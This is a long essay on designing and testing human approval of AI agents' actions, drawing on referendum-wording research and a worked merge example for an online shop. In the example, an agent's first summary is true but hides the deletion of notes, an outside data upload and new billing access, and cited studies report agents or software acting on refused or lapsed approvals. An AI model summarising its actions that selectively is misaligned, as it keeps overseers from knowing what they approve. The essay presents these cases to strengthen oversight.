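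The participants never had to show that they knew what a measure would do. *Yes, No, or No Idea?*, a summary of the research for the public from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, attributes some no votes to people who don't understand the question. But the researchers measured only how easy the text felt to read, and a title like "Protect Marriage" is very easy to read even for someone who doesn't know what the measure would do.

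People rated the measures after voting, so they may have found a measure easier because they had already supported it. The researchers also compared different measures rather than different wordings of the same one, although they adjusted for how familiar, interesting and important other voters found each measure. The laboratory votes matched the real results for 55 of the 64 measures, or 86%, but 49 of the measures had passed, so guessing that every measure would pass would have been right 77% of the time.

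Other evidence doesn't depend on ratings. In *Eye Movements Predict Large-Scale Voting Decisions*, Coronel, Bullock and colleagues (2021) tracked readers' eyes, because people look longer and more often at words they find difficult. They used the same numbers of measures and apparently the same 240 voters. When a measure gave these readers more trouble, more people in the actual election had voted no or left the question blank. In *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, Reilly and Richey (2011) examined 1,211 state measures from 1997 to 2007 and also found that voters skipped the less readable ones more often.

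If a builder rewrites an agent's summaries in simpler words, reviewers may approve more requests because the text feels easier to read. The builder therefore can't tell from a higher approval rate whether the new version is better. The builder has to test what reviewers understood, or whether they make better decisions.

### A shorter document that saved time but not money

Investment funds in the United States must give investors a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested a proposal to let funds send a summary of two to four pages instead. They randomly gave 186 Harvard employees the full prospectuses, the summaries, or the summaries with the option to request the full versions, which only a few people did. Each participant then divided two imaginary portfolios of $100,000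 among several funds and was paid 0.1% of the final value of one portfolio.

Half the funds took a sales charge of between 1.75% and 5.75% when someone bought them. Some participants were investing for only a month. To make up for a 2% charge in that time, a fund would have to beat one without a charge by about 24 percentage points on an annual basis, so the only sensible choice was to avoid the charges. The researchers could therefore use participants' choices to test their understanding, without asking them how well they had understood.

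People with the summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 minutes for those with the full prospectuses. But the summaries made no statistically significant difference to the fees people paid or to the past returns of the funds they chose. Participants investing for a month generally failed to avoid the charges, whichever document they had read. The summaries also didn't make people feel better about their decisions.

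The stakes were low, since even the highest charge would have cost a participant only about $5.75 in pay. People investing their own savings might take more care. The result still matters for agents because participants had information about costs and didn't use it well. Similarly, the statement "I found no backup" helps only reviewers who realise that they couldn't recover the deleted data. The shorter document did save nearly nine minutes without making people's choices measurably worse.

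### Three ways to test understanding

A tester can check understanding by asking about consequences. In the database example, the tester could ask, "If you approve, what will happen when one of the 12 customers tries to log in tomorrow?" Reviewers have to work out that those customers will have lost their accounts, because repeating that 12 records failed to convert doesn't answer the question. Such questions can give away the answer, so the tester should ask them only after the reviewer has decided.

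Reviewers can also restate the request in their own words, as if to a colleague who hasn't seen it. The tester should hide the summary first, or they may copy its phrases. Before the test, someone should list the facts a correct restatement must include, such as the permanent loss of the order histories. Restatements take longer to mark than answers to questions, but they can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about.

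A reviewer may understand a danger and still approve the request out of habit. Planted errors test the decision itself, but they don't show why someone missed an error, so they work best with the other two tests.

A decision can also conflict with what the person wants. *How Ballot Measure Wording Affects Preference-Consistent Voting* (Pierce, 2024) describes a survey experiment designed to test whether complex wording makes people more likely to vote against their own policy preferences. A builder can adapt this by asking reviewers in advance which losses they would never accept, then checking whether they approve a request that would cause one.

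### How the UK tests referendum questions

The UK's Electoral Commission assesses referendum questions before voters see them. Its *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) describes a test that relied heavily on restatement. Participants first answered the proposed question as if they were voting and marked any difficult words. They then explained what they thought it was asking, described what would change, and suggested improvements.

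The question repeatedly mentioned "devolved areas", meaning subjects such as health and education on which the Welsh Assembly could make some laws. Some people read this as "deprived areas" or "developing areas" and thought the Assembly would gain more power over those parts of Wales. Asking them whether the question was clear might not have revealed the mistake, because someone who reads "devolved" as "deprived" may find the question clear.

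Most participants voted in line with their intentions, including many who had misunderstood the question, so their votes alone would have made the wording look better than it was. A few voted no because they thought the Assembly would gain the power to raise taxes or that Wales would become independent. They said they would have voted yes if they had understood how limited the change was.

In its suggested redraft, the Commission replaced "devolved areas" with "subject areas" and listed some subjects the Assembly would still not control, including tax. An agent's summary may likewise need to mention what an action won't do, if tests show that reviewers assume the action does more than it does. Two legal experts had wanted the question to follow the statute's wording more closely, but the Commission concluded that voters wouldn't understand a question that cited sections of an act. It didn't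 have time to test all of its new phrases.

For the 2014 vote on Scottish independence, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In late 2012, the research company Ipsos tested the question by interviewing 203 people individually and another 62 in ten focus groups. According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, participants found it easy to understand, but both supporters and opponents of independence thought "Do you agree" favoured a yes vote. They expected the wording to sway only people who were very undecided or easily led. The Electoral Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the government accepted the change.

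The question about membership of the European Union needed more than one revision. When the Electoral Commission tested an earlier version in 2013, some participants didn't know that the UK was already a member, according to The Irish Times' *Some British voters do not know they are in EU, says electoral commission*. A later bill made the UK's existing membership clearer by asking, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Electoral Commission (2015) had this version tested in 5 focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones. People understood it, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only the option of remaining and a "yes" would keep things as they were.

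The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "yes" and "no" with the two outcomes. Voters answered this version in 2016. A builder can label the buttons on an approval request the same way, such as "Delete the 14 tests" and "Keep the 14 tests".

The Commission had considered similar wording in 2013, when participants found it the most neutral version. But it hadn't tried variations of the wording or heard from likely campaigners, so it told Parliament it would have to assess that version further before anyone used it (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 29th October 2013*, 2013). A builder should also test the exact wording reviewers will see, since a change that fixes one misunderstanding can cause another.

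Interviews like these are good for learning how people misread a text, but they can't measure how often the wording leads to a wrong decision. In Murray's *How much does the referendum question matter?*, a member of the team that tested the Scottish question says that such research can only examine whether people perceive a question as neutral. Large surveys can show that two wordings give different results, but nobody knows the "true" level of support to compare them with. Someone testing an agent's summaries has an advantage, because they can plant an error and know the correct answer.

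### A test for agent summaries

A small company could run a useful test with 20 people who will review the agent's requests in practice. They shouldn't have helped build the agent or seen the test cases before. If both programmers and non-programmers will approve requests, the company should recruit enough of each to report their results separately.

The company randomly divides the reviewers into two groups of ten. One group sees each summary as the product will show it. The comparison group also sees the full record, which consists of the user's instructions and the action log.

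The cases come from a pool of 60 requests based on real work, 15 of which contain a planted error. To plant an error, the tester changes a copy of the work, for instance so that 12 records fail to convert, and lets the agent write its summary as usual. Two people who know the work decide in advance whether a reviewer should approve each request, and replace any request they disagree about. None of the actions takes effect.

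Each reviewer judges 12 requests in random order, three of them with planted errors. Every request appears twice in each group, so each group makes 30 decisions on requests with planted errors and 90 on sound ones. The test uses 15 different errors because a result based on only three might depend mainly on how easy those three were to spot.

Reviewers should give a reason when they refuse. A reviewer may refuse a long request because they dislike one harmless part of it, and the tester would count this as a correct refusal unless they asked why. *All or Nothing*, a survey experiment on three real ballot measures with several provisions each, found evidence of a similar negativity bias, which was strongest for the most complex and least polarised issue. To avoid alerting reviewers to later errors, the tester can leave the questions about consequences until the end of the session and show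 a few of the summaries again then.

The table shows invented results.

| | Summary only | Summary and full record |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Correct refusals** | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| **Wrongful refusals** | 6 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| **Median time per request** | 25 seconds | 70 seconds |

A comparison group that sees the full record helps testers find out why reviewers miss an error. If reviewers catch the error with the full record but not with the summary alone, the summary probably leaves out something they need. If both groups miss it even though the summary states the danger, the tester should look at the wording, the layout and what the reviewers know about the work. If both groups miss an error that appears only in the log, a link to the log won't provide much protection.

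Wrongful refusals matter because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. They matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are faulty. At the rates in the first column, reviewers would refuse 18 of those, but also about 65 of the 980 sound requests. Nearly four in five refusals would be mistakes, and reviewers might start to ignore their own doubts.

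### How much 27 out of 30 can show

A catch rate of 27 out of 30 is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. One common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors, the usual limit for a 95% interval:

|27/30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 30)

If the true rate were 74.4%, the right-hand side would be 15.6 percentage points, which is the distance from 74.4% to 90%. At 96.5%, it would be 6.5 points, which is also the distance to 90%. The interval therefore runs from roughly 74% to 97%, so reviewers might miss as few as about one error in 30 or as many as one in four. Even if they caught all 30 errors, the interval would extend down to 89%.

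The calculation treats the 30 decisions as independent, but a careless reviewer may miss all three of their errors. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors each person sees and r measures how similar one person's results tend to be. If r is 0.2, the 30 decisions carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 71% to 97%. Recruiting more reviewers is therefore better than showing each of them more errors.

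The two groups' results are also hard to tell apart. Even if all the decisions were independent, a catch rate of 29 out of 30 with the full record would be consistent with anything from an 8-point disadvantage to a 23-point advantage over the summary alone. This formula gives the number of planted errors each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two catch rates, p₁ and p₂:

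n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 70% takes about 60 errors per group. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% takes about 200, or more if each reviewer sees several errors. A test with 30 errors per group can reveal a very bad summary, such as one that leads people to miss half the errors, but it can't show that a summary is as good as the full record.

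The test probably also overstates how well reviewers will do in their ordinary work. A quarter of its requests are faulty, reviewers know someone is studying them, and they don't have to get through dozens of other prompts first. That last difference matters because the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell steeply over a session.

### When to test again

The *Referendums (Scotland) Act 2020* limits how long an official assessment of a referendum question remains valid. The Electoral Commission doesn't have to reassess a question it has already assessed in the session of parliament in which the referendum will take place, and parliament can vote to accept an assessment from the previous session. When politicians proposed a second independence referendum, the Commission wanted to test the question again, even though voters had answered it in 2014. The Herald reported that the standard procedure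 takes up to 12 weeks.

An agent's summaries can change much faster than a referendum question. A company should repeat the test when it changes the model that writes the summaries, the instructions for writing them, the screen that displays them, or the types of action that need approval. It should also repeat the test every few months, because reviewers' habits can change even if the software doesn't. A test doesn't have to take as long as the Commission's. Beshears and colleagues heard about the proposed fund summary in mid-January 2008 and had preliminary results by the end of February.

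Each new test should include some fresh cases, because reviewers may remember old ones or hear about them from colleagues. Keeping some of the old cases for people who haven't seen them makes it easier to compare results over time.

### Planted errors in everyday work

A company can also plant errors among real requests, where reviewers are busy and don't expect them. If 20 people each answer 50 permission prompts a day and the software adds one planted error for every 100 prompts, they will see ten planted errors a day, or 200 in four working weeks. This method is less useful for rare decisions. A team that approves five database deletions a month would have to wait years for a precise estimate, so it should rely on the separate test.

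Planted errors use up some of the attention they are meant to measure. At 30 seconds each, ten errors a day would take the 20 reviewers five minutes in total, plus any time lost to the interruption. In return, the company learns whether the other 990 prompts achieve anything. If reviewers catch very few errors, it can remove many of the prompts and save far more time than the test took.

A more serious objection is that planting errors may cause distrust. Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, or start refusing sound requests to be safe. They may also dismiss a real danger as another test and fail to report it. The employer can reduce these risks by telling reviewers in advance that it will plant errors, but not when, and by not punishing individuals for their results. The software should identify a planted error as soon as the reviewer decides, so that reviewers know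 every other alarming request is real.

Immediate feedback may also help people improve, as it may have done for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate won't show how they would behave without planted errors. That matters less if the company keeps planting them, because reviewers will then be just as alert to real requests.

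These measures won't remove all the distrust, but some distrust is useful if reviewers have been believing whatever the agent writes. The company can tell whether reviewers have become too distrustful by comparing the rate of wrongful refusals before and after it starts planting errors. If wrongful refusals rise sharply while the catch rate stays the same, the company should plant fewer errors or go back to separate tests.

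## One approval worked through from plan to later check

A company can test how well its reviewers do in general, but it still has to combine the separate safeguards for each important request. The example and figures in this section are invented. Some of an online shop's customers appear in its database more than once, often because they ordered as guests before opening an account. The shop's manager tells an agent, "Merge the duplicate customer records and notify the customers affected."

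### The plan and a smooth first summary

The agent searches the database and plans twelve actions:

1. Save the list of matching records in the project folder.
2. Back up the customer database to the shop's own storage.
3. Restore the backup to a test copy and try the merge there.
4. Search again for duplicates just before the merge.
5. Merge 3,910 customer records into 1,840.
6. Get write access to the billing system.
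7. Move 2,950 invoices to the merged records.
8. Delete 2,316 old order notes.
9. Upload 1,840 names and email addresses to an outside mailing service.
10. Email those 1,840 people.
11. Compare the number of orders before and after the merge.
12. Write a report.

Order notes are remarks that staff add to an order, such as "promised a refund if the parcel is late". The agent plans to delete them because they refer to customer numbers that will no longer exist. It then asks for approval:

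> I found 1,840 customers who seem to have more than one record. I'll combine these records so that each customer's orders appear in one place, and let the customers know by email. I'll back up the customer database and do a trial run first. At the end, I'll check that no orders are missing.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but the manager can't learn from it that the agent will delete the order notes, give customers' addresses to another company and gain the power to change billing data. A manager who thinks of the notes may assume the promised backup covers them, but the shop keeps them in a separate database that isn't backed up. The final check counts only orders, so it would pass even if every note were gone.

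### Six safeguards in order

The shop's software first sorts the actions. Its rules allow the agent to search the database, save a list, count orders and write a report. An automatic check passes the backup and the trial run, because both stay in the shop's own storage. The other six actions go to the manager as four decisions: the merge, the order notes, the billing access with the invoices, and the upload with the emails. Nobody can recall an email, so the software also delays the emails until the day after the merge to give staff time to check a sample.

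The agent can save the list, make the backup and do the trial run before it asks. A checker then compares the summary with the log. The log supports the figure of 1,840 and shows that the agent restored the backup successfully. It also shows that 96 of the 1,840 matches are based only on a phone number. Two people in one household may share a number, and if the agent merged their records, one of them could see the other's orders.

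Next, the agent fills in the disclosure list:

| What to disclose | In this case |
|---|---|
| The main effect | 3,910 customer records become 1,840 |
| What the action deletes or replaces | 2,316 order notes |
| What the user can't undo | Deleting the notes, uploading the addresses and sending the emails |
| Who is affected | 1,840 customers, some of whom might see another person's orders |
| Access gained | Write access to billing data, including refunds, with no end date |
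| Departures from the request | The manager asked for neither the deletion nor an outside service |
| What the agent assumed or left unchecked | That a shared phone number means one person, and that the shop has an agreement with the mailing service |

The agent rewrites the summary to put effects before aims and to include the figures. "Let the customers know by email" becomes "give 1,840 names and email addresses to an outside mailing service and email those customers". The agent cuts the phrase about orders appearing in one place, since the manager already knows why they asked for the merge.

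A second model reads the manager's instructions and the log, which contains the order notes because the agent printed them while planning. It finds that 58 of the notes mention refunds or repairs that may still be open, and generates a question about whether the agent could keep the notes.

Finally, the software places the evidence for each figure on the same screen. Beside the number 96, it shows three of the phone matches. In one of them, the two records have different first names but the same street address. The manager can see in a few seconds that they probably belong to two people.

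### The final summary and the manager's answer

The manager now reads this:

> (1) May I merge 3,910 customer records into 1,840? I can undo this from a backup, which I've tested. Of the matches, 96 rest on a phone number alone, so some may be two different people, and one could then see the other's orders. (2) May I delete 2,316 order notes? You didn't ask me to delete them, I found no backup of them, and I can't undo this. (3) May I have write access to the billing system? I'd use it to move 2,950 invoices to the merged records, but it would also let me change invoices and issue refunds until you remove it. (4) May I give 1,840 names and email addresses to an outside mailing service and email those customers tomorrow? I can't undo either step, and I haven't checked whether the shop has an agreement with the service. If you refuse all four, the duplicates stay and the shop loses nothing.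 A second model raised this objection: "Of the order notes, 58 mention refunds or repairs that may still be open. Could the agent keep the notes?"

A single "approve" button would force the manager to accept the deletion in order to get the merge. The screen therefore offers a separate choice for each decision:

| Decision | Options | The manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Merge all 1,840; merge only the 1,744 that share an email address; leave the records alone | Merge the 1,744 |
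| Order notes | Delete them; keep them under the old customer numbers | Keep them |
| Billing | Allow access for one hour, to move these invoices only; leave the invoices where they are | Allow one hour |
| Emails | Use the outside service; use the shop's own mail server; send nothing | Use the shop's own server |

The manager can also ask a question, edit the email or refuse with a reason. If the manager refused the merge, the software would also withdraw the requests to move invoices and send email, because those steps depend on the merge.

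### Approving exact actions and limits

The software turns the manager's answer into permissions with limits, and shows them for a last confirmation:

| Action | Limit | When the approval lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Merge records | The 3,718 records on the approved list, into 1,744 | Midnight today |
| Move invoices | The 2,801 invoices that belong to those customers, with no refunds or changes to amounts | One hour after access begins |
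| Send emails | The approved text, once, to the 1,744 addresses on the list | 6 p.m. tomorrow |
| Delete order notes | Refused | Not applicable |

Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the password for the irreversible action only to a separate program. When the manager decides, the software stores the decision with a hash of the exact list or text. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

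Just before the action, the program recomputes the hash. It also checks that the agent went through the required approval step and that the manager decided under the version of the shop's rules that the software locked in at the start. If any check fails, the program blocks the action, and the request can go back to a person. If the manager edits the email, the record contains the original, the edit and the result, and the program sends only the result.

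The design fails if the agent can get the password another way. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, programming agents such as Claude Code can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands. The researchers showed they could reconstruct approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, but they didn't compare their design with an approval system in use.

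An agent given partial approval must finish what the manager approved and leave the rest alone. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these two duties separately. They gave three models 100 requests each in a simulated shop, once with the answer "approve" and once with "reject". The models carried out none of the rejected actions but left 7 of the 300 approved requests unfinished. In one case, a model made one approved cancellation and then asked again about another action the user had already approved.

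The software around a model can lose approvals too. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a user's approvals for two cancellations arrived together, only one cancellation went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, stored the user's approvals but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. These figures come from a small set of tasks repeated many times, so they show specific faults in particular versions of the software, not how often approvals fail in practice.

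An action can also go ahead after the user refuses it. Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links programs together. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after the user chose "Reject", and three of them had no step that checked the user's answer. The researchers had picked workflows whose approval paths were easy to interpret, so the true rate could differ. The shop can find such a fault in minutes by refusing a harmless trial request and checking that nothing happens. It should also approve one part of a trial request and refuse another.

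The software should return the manager's full answer to the agent, for example "Merge the 1,744 customers on the list and keep all order notes." When the researchers restated exactly what the user had approved, one model finished all 150 approved requests, compared with 142 on the same tasks without the restatement. The gain came from only three of the 30 tasks, so it could be due to chance, but returning the longer answer takes almost no extra effort.

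### Asking again when something changes

Just before the merge, the agent searches again and finds 17 more customers with duplicate records. They aren't on the approved list, so the software blocks their merge. The agent can still merge the 1,744 and ask about the other 17 separately.

Agents often depart from their plans, so asking again after every change would bring back the many prompts the shop was trying to avoid. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that how far an agent had departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed its code. The manager doesn't need to know, for example, that the agent is merging records in batches of 50 instead of 100. The software should ask again if a change would exceed a limit, affect people who weren't on the list or make a statement in the approved summary false.

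The shop shouldn't rely on the manager to notice such changes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents depart from what people expect. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than measured catch rates, but they support having software compare every action with the limits.

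Circumstances can change after a user approves a plan, even if the plan stays the same. In a test with simulated banking tools, Deng and colleagues had a user approve a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then lowered the balance, so that the transfer would breach the reserve. With each model, the software made the transfer anyway in all four cases. An approval that depends on a condition is therefore safe only if the software checks the condition again immediately before acting.

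In another test, the user sent a new message that withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. The software carried out the first transfer before it processed the message. A manager who changes their mind therefore needs a button that cancels the stored approval, because the software may not process a message to the agent in time.

An approval should also lapse once the agent has used it or its deadline has passed. Customers keep placing orders and changing their addresses, so a list that was accurate on Monday may be wrong by Friday. Next month's merge needs a new approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues would let software reuse an earlier decision only if the new case exactly matches the old one in every detail relevant to the decision, the rules are the same and the reviewer's authority is still valid. The software would still have to write a new record.

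### Keeping what the reviewer saw

If a customer complains later, the shop needs to know both what the agent did and what the manager thought they were approving. In February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transfer that their screen misdescribed, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The shop should therefore store the summary and evidence as the screen displayed them, along with the exact action the software was about to run. If the two differ, an investigator can tell that the manager never approved the real action.

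The record should also include the manager's identity, the time, the available choices and the version of the software that displayed them. It can't include what the manager learned elsewhere, such as from a conversation with a colleague.

A logged "yes" may not show that an action was approved in the way a firm's policy requires. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its log shows that an employee confirmed this in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the employee may well have wanted it sent.

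Agents often record their own approvals, so the shop also needs records that the agent can't write. After the emails go out, the mail server's log should list 1,744 messages, all to addresses on the approved list. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that every email has an entry. Zhao also points out that no record can establish what the approver understood.

These records contain customers' personal data, so storing everything and letting everyone see it would create a new risk. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), records should contain enough to reveal tampering but no more personal data than necessary, and access should depend on a person's role. The manager might see the whole merge, while a customer who asks might see only what happened to their own record.

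### When the approved summary turns out to be wrong

The next morning, before the emails go out, staff check 50 of the merged records. One of them combines two employees of the same company who had both ordered with its general office email address. The staff then search for other such cases and find 40 in total among the 1,744. The final summary included a warning about shared phone numbers but not about shared email addresses, and all six safeguards missed the problem. The staff were also somewhat lucky to find it, since a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the 40 cases about 69% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 125.

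The omission is material because the manager chose the email matches on the basis that they seemed safe, so the approval is void. Utah's courts applied the same remedy to a misleading ballot summary. The software also stops the emails and any further changes to invoices, because those approvals depended on the merge. A smaller error, such as a summary that said 2,801 invoices when the true number was 2,799, wouldn't justify this because the manager would have made the same choice.

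The agent asks again, with a summary that mentions the 40 cases. The manager tells it to separate those records using the backup, move their invoices back and leave the other 1,704 customers merged. None of the 40 has received a confusing email, because the software had left sending emails, the step nobody could undo, until last.

Staff may still have missed some wrong merges. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent they didn't instruct need their own ways to find out what it did, contest it and get a remedy. So the shop's email should tell customers how to report a wrong merge, and a person should handle those replies.

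### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on record-keeping and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for.

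Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because of its role in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose is among the listed uses. The shop's agent would therefore fall outside that annex. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would probably fall within it, and adding a human reviewer wouldn't change that.

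The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. *Article 14* requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people by biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

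The system's provider, usually the company that developed it, is mainly responsible for meeting the design requirements in Articles 12 and 14. *Article 26* sets duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

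None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

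Even when the rules apply, they won't require most of what the shop did. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and Article 12 doesn't mention keeping the summary that a reviewer saw. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about a system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A company with trained staff, complete logs and a stop button could still ask for approval using the agent's smooth first summary.

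### When the full procedure costs too much

The manager could have read the first summary in a minute. Suppose the full procedure takes 15 minutes instead, and make these further assumptions:

- The manager's time costs $1.50 a minute, so the 14 extra minutes cost $21.
- The checker and the second model cost $3 to run.
- One request in ten raises a needless question that takes 20 minutes to settle, which adds $3 per request on average.
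- One request in ten hides a material fault, and the procedure stops 60% of these.
- A fault that gets through costs the shop $2 for each customer in the merge.

The procedure then costs $27 per request and saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $2, or $0.12, per customer. It breaks even at

$27 ÷ $0.12 = 225 customers

For 1,840 customers, the expected saving is about $221, or eight times the cost. For 20 customers it is only $2.40, so a one-sentence request would be enough as long as the agent isn't deleting anything or gaining new access. The result depends heavily on the share of faults the procedure stops. At 13.6%, the catch rate Anthropic measured for people reading permission prompts, the procedure would break even at about 990 customers.

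Some losses can be large even when few customers are involved. An agent with write access to billing data could mistakenly issue a large refund while merging just two records. The shop should therefore review that access separately, even for a small merge.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of building the procedure. If building it takes 40 hours, which is $3,600 at the manager's rate, the shop needs about 19 merges of this size to recover the money. A shop that merges its records once a year would do better to refuse the agent billing access and the power to delete notes from the start, which takes a few minutes and means nobody has to judge a request for either.
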